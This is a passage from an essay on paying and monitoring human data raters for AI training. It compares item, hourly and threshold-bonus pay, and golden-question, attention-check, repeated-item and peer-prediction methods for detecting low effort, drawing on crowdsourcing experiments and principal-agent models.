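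Ho and colleagues think the extra money worked because the pay was never really fixed. A buyer on Mechanical Turk can reject a piece of work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers her approval rating. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* makes the same point, that workers know someone will look at their work and behave accordingly. To test this, Ho and colleagues promised some proofreaders their 50 cents if they found at least one mistake. These workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee when there was no bonus, and 1.3 fewer when everyone got the extra $1.

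They describe the choice with a version of the principal-agent model, an economic model in which one party pays another whose effort it cannot fully observe. The worker chooses the quality of work *q* that maximises

U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q),

where *p* is the base pay, *b* is any bonus, the two probabilities are her own beliefs about her chances of receiving them, and *c* is the trouble of doing work of that quality. The standard model leaves out her doubts about getting the base pay.

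Suppose a rater thinks a careful job has a 95% chance of acceptance and a skimmed one 75%, and she would need 25 cents to make up for the extra effort of being careful. With no bonus and a fee of 50 cents, care raises her expected pay by 0.20 × 50 = 10 cents, so she skims. With a fee of $1.50, care raises it by 30 cents, so she reads carefully. If the project pays the fee whether or not it accepts the work, care doesn't raise her pay, however high the fee is.

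In this model, a higher flat rate improves quality only because raters are afraid of losing it. That may be why Mason and Watts saw no improvement. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instructions in that experiment had already given workers an idea of what they had to do to get paid. Relying on fear of rejection is also unfair, because a careful rater can lose her fee when a buyer makes a mistake.

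A project therefore needs other grounds for choosing its flat rate, chiefly the market rate for the work and what raters need to live on. The rate per item should depend on how long careful work takes. Suppose half of a project's raters spend four minutes on an item and half spend one minute. The average is two and a half minutes, so a manager who wants to pay $15 an hour might set the rate at 62.5 cents an item. A careful rater, taking four minutes per item, would then earn $9.38 an hour.

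### By the item or by the hour

A rater paid $1 an item earns $15 an hour if she works carefully and takes four minutes on each item, and $60 an hour if she skims each one in a minute. She might feel bad about skimming or worry about getting caught, but she earns $45 an hour more by doing it.

Paying by the item also makes raters skip hard items, or rush through them if they can't choose which items they rate. If careful work takes two minutes on some comparisons and eight on others, a $1 fee pays $30 an hour on the short ones and $7.50 on the long ones. The developer often needs a careful opinion most on the long ones.

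Suppose the project pays $15 an hour instead. A rater then earns nothing extra by finishing an item sooner, so she can take the time to read a long answer to the end. But she also loses no pay if she stops working. She could skim 15 items in a quarter of an hour, watch television for the other 45 minutes, and still complete as many items in the hour as a colleague who worked carefully throughout. The project also pays more for slow work. If a rater takes six minutes per item instead of four without being any more accurate, each item costs $1.50 instead of $1.

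Managers usually respond to idle time with a quota, which can bring back the problem hourly pay was meant to solve. If the quota is 20 items an hour, a rater who needs four minutes to judge an item carefully can meet it only by skimming about one item in three. The Robodebt staff had targets like this. A quota is safe only if a careful rater can meet it comfortably. A quota that low will catch raters who do almost nothing, but it will miss those who skim and then rest.

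The classic evidence favours payment by output. Ho and colleagues describe a study by the economist Edward Lazear of a car-glass company whose workers performed significantly better after it switched from an hourly wage to payment for each unit installed. This result may not carry over to labelling, because customers will notice a leaking windscreen, but a rater's failure to draw a box around a pedestrian may never be noticed. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) studied work closer to rating in *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*. They compared volunteers with workers on several pay schemes doing the same difficult online task, and concluded that a project can use financial incentives to trade quality for speed.

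### Adding a bonus for accuracy

Paying raters only for correct items often fails to encourage accuracy, because they can still earn more by rushing. A project that wants accuracy might try it because ordinary item pay rewards speed and hourly pay rewards attendance. Suppose a careful rater completes 15 items an hour and gets 90% right, while a rater who skims completes 60 and gets 55% right. At $1 for each correct item, the careful rater earns $13.50 an hour and the one who skims earns $33.

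A bonus for reaching a threshold works better. In the last two rows of the table, the project scores 20 items with known answers in each batch and pays the bonus for the whole batch to any rater who gets at least 16 right. The careful rater passes 96% of the time and the rater who skims passes 2% of the time.

| Pay scheme | Careful rater, average per hour | Rater who skims, average per hour |
|---|---|---|
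| $1 an item | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| $1 a correct item | $13.50 | $33.00 |
| 20 cents an item, plus 80 cents an item if the batch passes | $14.48 | $12.91 |
| $12 an hour, plus $3 an hour if the batch passes | $14.87 | $12.06 |

When raters are paid per item, the bonus must be more than about 3.4 times the base for careful raters to earn more than those who skim. On the 20-cent base in the table, a careful rater who fails a batch through bad luck earns only $3 an hour for it. With hourly pay, careful raters earn more even with a much smaller bonus, and they still get $12 an hour for a failed batch. However, the bonus must be large enough to outweigh the appeal of resting for most of the hour.

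Some of Ho's proofreaders received the extra $1 only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. With this threshold bonus, they found 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. The unconditional $1 had produced the same gain, but average pay was 97 cents with the threshold and $1.50 without it. Each additional mistake found therefore cost about 36 cents with the threshold bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one. On the picture task, workers with a threshold bonus did better than every other group, including those on a flat $1.50.

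Guaranteeing the base pay made no significant difference to proofreaders who had a threshold bonus. A project that offers a worthwhile bonus can therefore probably guarantee the rest of a rater's pay.

The bonus has to be big enough to notice. Ho and colleagues tried bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents and $1 on the 50-cent base. The 5-cent bonus made no visible difference, and raising the bonus from 50 cents to $1 added little. These results help explain two earlier experiments that had seemed discouraging. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw and colleagues offered a 3-cent bonus on top of 30 cents and saw little effect. Yin and colleagues compared bonuses from 4 to 32 times the base pay and found no difference between them, perhaps because even the smallest was large enough to get people's full effort.

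The threshold mattered less, within limits. Bonuses for finding 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found produced similar improvements, although the evidence for the 25% threshold was weaker. A threshold of 100% produced no clear improvement, possibly because some workers gave up on it. Workers who had to find "at least 5" mistakes found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25%, even though 25% of 20 mistakes is 5. Neither group knew how many mistakes there were, so workers with the percentage target may have aimed higher to be safe. The percentage target worked better in a single short session, but raters who stay for months will learn how many mistakes they need to find to earn the bonus.

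In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, people pressed fewer keys when a bonus was due in two or four weeks than when it was due within a day. They also pressed fewer for a lottery ticket, such as a 1% chance of $1 per 100 points, than for a guaranteed 1 cent. Describing a 40-cent bonus as money that people already had and could lose increased effort slightly more than describing it as a gain, but the difference was not statistically significant. A small, guaranteed and prompt bonus should therefore motivate raters more than a monthly prize draw of the same total value.

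### Whether more effort would help

Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. They compared four tasks, each of which paid a base of 50 cents and a possible bonus of $1, and used time spent as a measure of effort.

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Did the bonus improve quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute | Yes |
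| Judging whether pictures are identical | Yes, 0.17 more correct pairs per extra minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No | Not significantly |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No | No |

The two failures had different causes. Workers copying handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, which left little to gain. Accuracy on the speech recordings was only 75.4%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but a bonus may not help a person make out a word in an unfamiliar accent. Camerer and Hogarth's older review of 74 papers reached a similar conclusion about laboratory experiments, finding that performance pay helped on tasks where more effort improves the results.

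Ho and colleagues propose a cheap test that a project can run before it commits to a bonus. A few raters do the task for a fixed fee, and the project plots the time each rater took against the quality of their work. If quality rises with time, a bonus may be worth its cost; otherwise, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

However, the plot compares different people, so it can mislead. Suppose an expert needs one minute to reach 80% accuracy and a novice needs four. The plot would be flat, although each might do better with more time. It could also slope upwards because conscientious people are slower and more accurate. Ho and colleagues say that their comparison across tasks is not causal evidence, and it covers only four tasks. A stronger pilot would pick half the items at random and keep the answer button inactive on them until a careful reader would have finished. If the same raters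 are more accurate on those items, the extra time is helping.

The pilot also needs items with known answers. Finding pedestrians in photographs can work, because a second look often reveals one the rater missed. Careful readers disagree about which of two drafts of a condolence letter is better, so the pilot can't use that kind of task. A bonus for agreeing with the majority on it would reward raters for guessing what other people will say.

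### Clear instructions and higher pay

When instructions are vague, a rater may try hard and still be wrong because she has misunderstood the task. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested instructions and pay together in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They asked 307 people, recruited through the platform Prolific, to judge from 100 photographs of building entrances whether each entrance was barrier-free for a wheelchair user.

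Laux and colleagues borrowed the distinction between rules and standards from legal theory. A rule specifies in advance what is allowed, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a standard leaves that to judgement, like a ban on excessive speed. Annotators judged whether entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. One group got rules saying that the entrance must have no step, that a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres is acceptable, and that a ramp must have a handrail. A second group got the same rules without the doorstep limit or the handrail requirement. A third got a standard, that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base payment if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

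| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Standard | 74.9% |
| With the accuracy bonus | 80.1% |
| Without the bonus | 78.2% |
| Full rules and the bonus together | 86.7% |

Rules raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points over the standard, and the bonus raised it by about 2. The paper's subtitle refers to "higher pay", but the bonus depended on accuracy, so the experiment does not show how a higher flat rate would affect accuracy.

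In Vroom's terms, instructions affect expectancy, the belief that effort will lead to success, while pay affects the value of succeeding. A rater who has only the standard can study a ramp for a minute and still not know whether the missing handrail matters. Offering her £3 makes a right answer more attractive but does not help her recognise it. Annotators who took longer were more accurate only if they had the full rules. The bonus also made a significant difference only among those with the full rules. Clear rules seem to have made extra effort more useful, although Laux and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the bonus worked better with rules than without.

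The experiment may make rules look better, and bonuses worse, than they are, because the researchers applied the same rules to decide the correct answers. An annotator who sensibly thought that a gentle ramp without a handrail was accessible lost a mark. Part of the 11-point gain therefore comes from knowing the project's definition. That is still a real gain for a project that wants everyone to apply one definition, but detailed rules could suppress raters' own views or a specialist's judgement in projects that are paying for those.

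The £3 bonus was also a weak reward for extra care. A rater who is right 75% of the time has a 53% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 checked answers right, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance. Improving by those five points would therefore add only about 46 pence to a rater's expected pay. Checking more answers would distinguish careful raters from careless ones more reliably, which would make the same bonus a stronger incentive.

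Annotators with the bonus spent 27% longer on each image. With hourly pay, the project would bear the cost of that time. Laux and colleagues point out that an organisation could avoid this cost by paying per image, but the annotators would then bear it. Anyone who took 27% longer and missed the bonus would earn about a fifth less per hour. Rules added about 15% to the time compared with the standard, but they need writing only once, and annotators also reported trouble with fewer images. A later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2025), argues that developers have an economic incentive to invest in both. Based on the experiment's figures, they should spend on the instructions first.

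### Whether pay can make people try less

According to self-determination theory, pay can crowd out intrinsic motivation. Gneezy's *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior* describes two ways this could happen. A payment can change how people see a task, and if it is too small, they may try less than they would have without pay. Or the payment may motivate people while it lasts but leave them less interested in the task than before.

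The original evidence concerned what happens after payment stops. In a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci, students played with a puzzle in three sessions, and some of them earned money for solving it in the second session. In the third, when nobody was paid and everyone could do as they liked, the students who had earned money spent less time on the puzzle than the others.

*Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998; journal version 2000) is the best-known evidence that small payments do harm while they are being paid. Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels (about $17) each to take a 50-question test, and told most of them they would also earn money for each correct answer.

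| Extra pay per correct answer | Average number correct, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern outside the laboratory, among pairs of high-school students who collected donations for charity from door to door. Pairs who were told only that the cause was important collected 239 shekels on average. Those who were also promised 1% of what they collected raised 154, and those promised 10% raised 219. Most people don't expect this pattern. When other students were asked to act as employers, 87% chose to pay their test-taker the 0.1 shekel, which cost them money and apparently made the results worse.

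The fall in test scores was not large compared with the differences between students. A gap of that size between the unpaid and lowest-paid groups would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Much of the gap came from students who gave up. Eleven of the 40 students on the lowest rate got fewer than 16 answers right, against six of the 40 who earned nothing extra. Among the rest, the lowest-paid students averaged 30.7 and the unpaid students 33.1, which was not a statistically significant difference. The fundraising result cannot be explained only by people giving up, because even the ten most successful pairs on 1% collected much less than the ten most successful unpaid pairs.

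Rustichini himself later failed to reproduce the fall in test scores. In *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, Dessí and Rustichini (2011) gave 278 students in Toulouse 27 questions from an intelligence test. Students paid €15 for taking part averaged 18.0 correct answers, those paid a further 1 cent per correct answer averaged 18.2, and those paid €1 per correct answer and no fee averaged 19.4. The students on €1 an answer spent longer on the test, but none of the differences in scores was statistically significant. Dessí and Rustichini suggest that most students wanted to know how clever they were and tried hard regardless of pay.

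Dessí and Rustichini also tried to establish why a tiny payment might do harm. One theory is that people infer from the offer of payment that the task must be hard or boring. Another is that people see a flat fee as part of a bargain in which they do their best in return, and that a price for each answer replaces this with a purely commercial bargain. They found that the second theory explained their results better overall. If it is right, a salaried reviewer could resent a 2-cent bonus for each error she finds, because it would put a very low price on something she already regarded as her job.

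On dull work, a very small payment can increase effort rather than reduce it. In an experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, one of the 18 groups earned 1 cent for every 1,000 points, or about 2 cents for ten minutes of pressing keys. This group scored 24% more than people who earned nothing extra. DellaVigna and Pope had asked 208 academic experts to predict the results, and on average they expected the payment to reduce effort by 12%.

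DellaVigna and Pope concede that pressing keys was too dull for payment to reduce people's interest in it, so crowding out could still occur in more interesting work. Laux and colleagues cite three meta-analyses which agree that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting work but disagree about interesting work. Since most labelling is also uninteresting, crowding out should be a small risk there. It could be a larger risk among volunteers, or among red-teamers who enjoy the puzzle of breaking a system.

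But labelling can be less dull than pressing keys. Crowdworkers in Posch's survey rated enjoyment as a reason for working almost as highly as pay. These experiments were also too short to show whether a months-long bonus leaves raters less willing to take care once it ends. A project can limit both risks by avoiding token bonuses and any bonus it can't afford to continue.

### Choosing a scheme and noticing when it fails

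To find the lowest fair price for an item, a project should first time people known to work carefully, then multiply their time per item by the hourly wage it intends to pay. It should pay by the hour unless the items are very similar and it checks accuracy often enough that raters lose money by rushing. Before considering a bonus, it should write clear rules wherever it wants raters to apply a single definition, and then run Ho's pilot.

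| What the pilot finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is already close to the maximum | Pay a flat rate; a bonus has little to improve |
| Accuracy is low and rises with time spent | Add a threshold bonus |
| Accuracy is low and does not rise with time spent | Improve the instructions, train the raters or find others with the right skills, then repeat the pilot |
| There are no agreed right answers to measure accuracy against | Pay by the hour, with no accuracy bonus |

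The threshold should be one that careful raters nearly always reach and careless raters seldom do. The right bonus size is less clear. The bonuses that worked in Ho's experiments were equal to or double the base pay for a task of a few minutes, and few employers could afford that for a permanent job. A project can randomly assign raters different bonuses for a few weeks and keep the smallest one that improves accuracy. The project would need a separate test for raters who work with an AI's suggestions, because the people in these experiments worked without them.

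When item pay is failing, raters tend to spend less time on each item from week to week, their accuracy falls, and long items go unclaimed. Some speeding up is normal, since Laux's annotators also got faster as they went along but tended to become more accurate. When hourly pay is failing, raters tend to spend more time on each item without becoming more accurate, or the records show bursts of quick answers separated by long gaps.

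If almost everyone or almost nobody wins a bonus, it no longer gives raters a reason to take more care. When accuracy improves only on the items that count towards the bonus, raters have learned to recognise which items are checked. The pay is probably too low for the time that careful work takes if the most accurate raters are the first to leave.

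## Checking work so that careful effort is rewarded

A bonus for accuracy can reward care only if the project can measure accuracy. Most projects measure it with golden questions, items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. Suppose a rater gets 62% of the difficult golden questions right. The project needs to know whether she lacks skill or effort, because training helps only with skill.

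### Telling low effort from low skill

Take a task with two possible answers, such as choosing the better of two replies. A rater attempts a share *e* of the items with care and gets a proportion *q* of those right. She answers the rest at random and gets half of them right, so that

accuracy = e × q + (1 − e) × 0.5.

One accuracy figure can't reveal both *e* and *q*. A project can get round this by including some golden questions so easy that it knows *q* in advance. Suppose people who are certainly paying attention get 98% of the easy ones right, and this rater gets 74%. Then

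e = (0.74 − 0.5) / (0.98 − 0.5) = 0.5,

which means that she reads about half the items. Her 62% on the hard questions must equal 0.5 × q + 0.25, so *q* on those is 0.74. She could get from 62% to 74% by reading every item, but she would need more skill to go higher.

Three raters with the same score on hard questions can therefore need quite different treatment:

| Easy golden questions right | Hard golden questions right | Share read with care | Accuracy on hard items when trying | What would help |
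|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 62% | 1.00 | 62% | Training or clearer guidelines |
| 74% | 62% | 0.50 | 74% | Both training and a reason to try |
| 62% | 62% | 0.25 | 98% | A reason to try |

The calculation assumes that a rater puts the same effort into easy and hard items. If the rater in the middle row gives up quickly on hard items and reads only 30% of them, her accuracy when trying is 90%, and she has far more skill than the table suggests. If she sees that hard items need more attention and reads 80% of them, her accuracy when trying is only 65%. The project also has to make sure that careless answers are right half the time. A rater who always picks the longer reply will score well if the longer reply is usually correct, so the correct reply should be the shorter one in half the golden questions.

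A rater may also skim everything instead of reading half the items closely. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe this by adding a term for care, θ, to the formula that reward models use:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(r_A − r_B)).

At θ = 1 the rater is fully careful, and at θ = 0 she answers at random. At θ = 0.5, she gets 88% of easy items right, compared with 98% for a careful rater, and 62% of hard items, compared with 73%. The earlier calculation would imply that she reads 79% of the items and gets only 65% of the hard ones right when she tries. Some of the errors it would attribute to low skill come from skimming, because a quick look is often enough to answer an easy question.

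Small samples also make scores imprecise. A rater who scores 74% on 50 easy golden questions may have read anywhere from about 25% to 75% of their items carefully. With 200 questions, the range narrows to about 37% to 63%. A project can learn something useful about a whole team from a week's golden questions, but it should collect several weeks' worth before drawing conclusions about one person.

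### What each kind of check misses

Liu, Cai and colleagues give two requirements for a golden question. The answer must be certain, because when raters are almost evenly split, one who picks the less popular answer may still have thought hard about it. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will be careful only on the golden questions. These requirements conflict when most of the work is close calls. A rater who has seen fifty pairs of reasonable condolence letters will easily recognise a pair in which one letter insults the widow as a test.

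To find such questions cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to pick out the comparisons where its predicted preference was furthest from 50–50. They tried this on six preference datasets. In most of them, among the tenth of items where the model was most certain, its prediction matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time. The answer key can still contain errors, and if 5% of its answers are wrong, even a perfect rater will score 95%. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts review the model's selection before anyone uses it.

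Many surveys instead use attention checks, which are questions containing an instruction to select a particular answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared the two methods on 90 raters from Prolific. Each rater had to pick the safer of two chatbot replies in nine comparisons. Seven had fairly clear answers and served as ordinary comparisons, and two were checks. Half the raters got golden questions as checks. The other half got the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular reply. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right.

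| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven items, raters who passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven items, raters who failed a check |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Golden questions separated careful and careless raters by 11 percentage points, and attention checks by 7. On seven items, the 4-point difference is less than a third of one answer, and with only 45 raters in each group it could easily be chance. Because every rater faced some kind of check, the experiment shows how well checks sort raters but not whether they make raters more careful. Golden questions' advantage is still plausible, because an attention check tests only whether a rater noticed a sentence. In one version, the added line told raters to select a reply that explained how to humiliate an ex-partner online. A rater who missed the line but judged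 the two replies carefully would have failed.

Checking response times can identify raters who answer faster than anyone could read, but a long time does not prove that a rater was working. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) paid people on Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around faces in photographs. When they split the work so that nobody had to label more than three faces at a time, the average task took about ten minutes, compared with three minutes for whole photographs, and the boxes were no more accurate. The recorded time ran from accepting a task to submitting it, so it included any time the rater spent doing something else.

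Agreement with an expert or with other raters is the usual resort when there is no answer key. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how much it reveals about effort. Their model is the same as the one above, with careful reading on a share *e* of the items and coin tosses on the rest. If careful raters choose the first reply with probability *p*, and the expert chooses it with probability *p_x*, the rater and the expert agree with probability

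1/2 + 2e × (p − 1/2) × (p_x − 1/2).

If careful readers, including the expert, each have a 60% chance of preferring the first of two condolence letters, a rater who reads both letters carefully will agree with the expert 52% of the time, and one who reads neither will agree 50% of the time. Telling these two raters apart would take thousands of such items. Using four real datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many expert checks the best possible statistical test would need to distinguish a fully careful rater from a less careful one. Where most comparisons were close calls, the test needed between 100 and 500 checks per rater. A rater might do 1,000 comparisons a week, and a company that could afford to have experts redo several hundred of them could have experts do the work instead.

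They propose showing some items to the same rater twice. A rater who prefers the unpopular letter will probably prefer it again next week, whereas a coin toss matches an earlier coin toss only half the time. If δ measures how often careful people change their minds, her two answers match with probability

1/2 + e × (1 − δ) / 2.

With δ at 0.02, a fully careful rater gives the same answer to both copies of an item 99% of the time. The formula implies 74.5% for a rater who reads half the items, but it assumes that she pays the same attention to both copies. If she instead has an independent 50% chance of reading each copy, she reads both in a quarter of cases, and the figure falls to about 62%. A manager who uses the formula unadjusted would therefore underestimate her effort.

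The method also depends on careless answers being random. A rater who always chooses the longer reply can be perfectly consistent without reading either one. Swapping the order of the two replies exposes raters who always click on the left, but not those who choose by length.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Golden question | Wrong answers on clear items | Carelessness on close calls; raters who recognise the test |
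| Attention check | Raters who don't read instructions | Raters who read the instructions and skim the rest |
| Response time | Answers too fast to be real | Idle time; slow but careless work |
| Agreement with others | Unusual raters | Errors that everyone shares; the difference between carelessness and an honest minority view |
| Repeated item | Random answers, even where opinions differ | Consistent shortcuts and consistent misunderstandings |

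Different checks miss different problems, so two cheap checks can catch more than one expensive one. For example, a project could repeat some of the close calls and include golden questions in which the longer reply is wrong. When raters see an AI's suggested answer, the project also needs sentinel tasks, in which it already knows the suggestion is wrong.

### How much checking makes care worthwhile

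Suppose that a careful judgement takes four minutes and a hasty one takes one minute. At $15 an hour, the three extra minutes are worth 75 cents to the rater. Care raises her accuracy from 60% to 90%. The project audits a share *a* of her items at random, and pays a bonus *B* for every audited item she got right. Care is worth her while if

a × B × (0.9 − 0.6) ≥ $0.75.

The bonus has to be $50 for each correct audited item if 5% of items are audited, but only $5 if half are. The last column of the table shows how much a careful rater's bonus on a batch of 20 items varies by luck, as a standard deviation around her average of $45.

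| Share of items audited | Bonus needed per correct audited item | Audited items in a batch of 20 | Typical effect of luck on the batch bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50.00 | 1 | $15.00 |
| 10% | $25.00 | 2 | $10.61 |
| 20% | $12.50 | 4 | $7.50 |
| 50% | $5.00 | 10 | $4.74 |

The project pays a careful rater the same average bonus, $2.25 an item, at every audit rate, so the rate mainly changes who bears the risk. At 5%, a careful rater gets $50 for nine batches out of ten and nothing for the tenth, while a careless one still gets $50 for six out of ten, which few people would consider fair payment.

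Careless work also earns an average bonus of $1.50 an item. As with any payment for correct items, a rater who can take unlimited items will still earn more by rushing. The project can limit how many items each rater gets, or it can take $1.50 an item off the flat fee. Cutting the fee removes the reward for careless work but puts more of a careful rater's income at risk.

Checking with golden questions costs money because the project pays raters for answers it already has. If one item in five is a golden question, each new label costs 25% more, and if half are, it costs twice as much. A project with plenty of golden questions can check often and offer small bonuses, while one that relies on specialists to audit each item it checks will check less often and have to offer larger bonuses.

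The quality of the golden questions matters as much as their number. If the questions are so easy that care raises accuracy only from the 88% achieved by skimming to 98%, the bonus would have to be $150 at a 5% audit rate. Easy questions are useful for diagnosing effort, but a bonus should depend on questions that careful raters nearly always get right and hasty ones often get wrong. Comparing the two replies about ibuprofen is a good example, because the longer, more reassuring reply leaves out the danger.

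Raters must also believe that the bonus will arrive. Hettiachchi and colleagues paid people 4 cents for each photograph, plus a later bonus of 4 cents for every additional face they labelled correctly. Accuracy was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 73.7 when people knew the whole payment in advance. Hettiachchi and colleagues think people were unwilling to do the extra work without guaranteed payment, even though the account offering the work had a 99% approval rate.

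### How raters respond to more checks

The arithmetic above treats care as a choice between two levels. In practice, a rater can be slightly less careful and see whether anything happens. Liu, Cai and colleagues and Liu, Wang and colleagues both study this with a principal-agent model. The company first announces how many items it will check, *n*, and what it will pay. The rater then chooses the level of effort *e* that gives her the most of

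U = G(w) − E(e),

where *w* is her pay, *G* is the satisfaction she gets from it and *E* is the trouble of working that carefully. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, so she dislikes gambling with her income. The company wants the value of her data minus her pay.

Both papers compare the company's result with an ideal in which it could see a rater's effort and pay for it directly. Because it can't, the company has to base pay on checks, which even a careful rater can fail through bad luck. She will accept that risk only for higher pay, so the company does worse than in the ideal. More checks reduce the role of luck and narrow the gap. If raters didn't mind risk, there would be no gap, however few checks the company made.

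With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when the company pays a fixed bonus for passing a test, and to 1/n when pay rises in proportion to the rater's score. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other scheme can make it shrink faster than 1/n. The table sets the shortfall with 25 checks at 100 for both schemes.

| Number of checks per rater | Remaining shortfall, pass-or-fail bonus | Remaining shortfall, pay in proportion to score |
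|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 42 | 25 |
| 400 | 18 | 6 |
| 1,600 | 8 | 2 |

With a pass-or-fail bonus, making four times as many checks cuts the shortfall to a little under half. Going from 25 checks to 100 removes 58% of it, and the next 300 checks remove only another 24% of the original shortfall. A manager can't use the formula to work out how many checks to make, because the shortfall in dollars depends on how much her raters dislike risk and effort, which she doesn't know. She also can't use it to work out which scheme is better with 25 checks, since the two may start from different shortfalls. The rates also come from approximations that work best when *n* is large.

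In ordinary statistics, the risk of misjudging someone falls much faster than this as the sample grows. It falls slowly here because the rater adapts. Under the earlier bonus for getting at least 16 of 20 known items right, a rater with 90% accuracy passes 96% of the time, and if she eases off to 85%, she passes 83% of the time. With 200 known items and the same 80% pass mark, she is practically certain to pass at 90% accuracy and has a 98% chance at 85%, so the extra checks make it safer for her to take less care.

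The pass mark should rise with the number of checks. A rater who must get 174 of 200 golden questions right, or 87%, passes about 93% of the time if her accuracy is 90% and about a quarter of the time if it is 85%. With a batch of 20, the same pass mark would require 18 right, and a careful rater with 90% accuracy would fail about a third of the time. A project that adds up golden questions over a month instead of a day can therefore set its threshold much closer to the accuracy it wants.

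The Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues used a pass-or-fail bonus and only two checks per rater, far too few to test the predicted rate. They recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because raters can learn to recognise a smaller set. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention an older rule of thumb for estimating a rater's quality, which sets the number of golden questions at the square root of the number of labels she provides, or 20 for 400 labels.

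Liu, Wang and colleagues relied on calculation. They used AI preference models to estimate how careful raters would split on items in the four datasets, assumed particular attitudes to money and effort, and worked out what a company would gain. Repeated items generally brought it closer to the ideal than expert checks did, above all in the dataset with the most close calls. The reason is that a repeated item carries more information about effort. They measure this with a quantity called Fisher information,

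I = c² / (1 − c²e²),

where *c* is how strongly the chance of passing a check depends on effort. For repeated items, *c* is 1 − δ. For expert checks, it is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(p_x − 1/2). If careful raters and the expert each choose the popular answer 80% of the time, *c* is 0.36, compared with 0.98 for repeated items when δ is 0.02. For a rater who reads 90% of the items, one repeated item is then worth about 30 expert checks. But nobody in these calculations always picks the longer reply, and δ was an assumption. A project should measure it by asking people it trusts to judge the same items twice.

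Paying in proportion to the score looks better in theory, but it sets no minimum standard, and a rater may decide that a mediocre score pays well enough. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders responded well to a threshold, and neither of these papers tried proportional pay on real raters. A bonus with several steps, say at 80%, 85% and 90%, is a reasonable compromise, because a rater who is safely past one step can still earn more by reaching the next.

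### Judgements without a known answer

Golden questions can show whether a rater is paying attention, but they can't directly reward careful thought about which of two condolence letters is kinder. Economists and computer scientists have developed methods for this, called peer prediction, which base a rater's pay on how her answers relate to other people's.

The simplest way to reward agreement is to pay a rater when her choice matches that of another rater chosen at random. Suppose each rater picks the better of two replies. If both read carefully and are independently right 90% of the time, they match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. If one of them clicks at random, they match on 50%. A rater therefore earns more by being careful, as long as she expects the other rater to be careful too. But if everyone always chooses the first reply, they match every time without reading anything.

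Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 remedy scores two raters by how often they agree on the same item, minus how often one rater's answer to one item matches the other's answer to a different item. Two raters who always choose the first reply score 1 − 1 = 0, and two who click at random score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Two careful raters who agree on 82% of items score 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, if the better reply comes first half the time. Raters can still earn money by agreeing on a shortcut whose answer varies with the item, such as choosing the longer reply.

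Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each rater for her own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it. An answer earns

log (actual share who chose it / average predicted share),

and accurate predictions earn something extra. Suppose 40% of raters choose the second letter, but raters on average predicted 30%. Choosing it earns log(0.40/0.30) = 0.29, while choosing the more popular letter loses log(0.70/0.60) = 0.15. Answers that are more common than people expected earn the most. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who prefers the second letter tends to expect more company than other raters predict for her, so she expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common.

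In the experiment with the 3-cent bonus, Shaw and colleagues tested social and financial incentives on online workers doing content analysis, which involved reading material and answering set questions about it. Workers did better than chance overall, though their results depended heavily on how difficult the question was. They were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think about how their peers would respond and combined this with a financial incentive. The other incentives generally had weak effects.

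This is encouraging for peer prediction, but the money may not have worked the way the theory describes. Thinking about what other people will say could by itself make a worker reread the material. The weak results for other incentives are also little evidence about money, since the bonus was so small. Workers in India did significantly worse than American workers whatever the incentive. Shaw and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with answers that a researcher could score, so their findings may not carry over to matters of taste.

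A later experiment with a sample of 68,000 suggests looking at skill first. According to *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies*, screening people for the relevant mental abilities and training them to code text raised accuracy well above that of comparison groups, and above that achieved with Bayesian Truth Serum. A scoring rule can motivate people to report what they think, but it can't teach them to analyse a text. A project should therefore run the effort and skill calculation before investing in elaborate payments.

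### Protecting honest minority views

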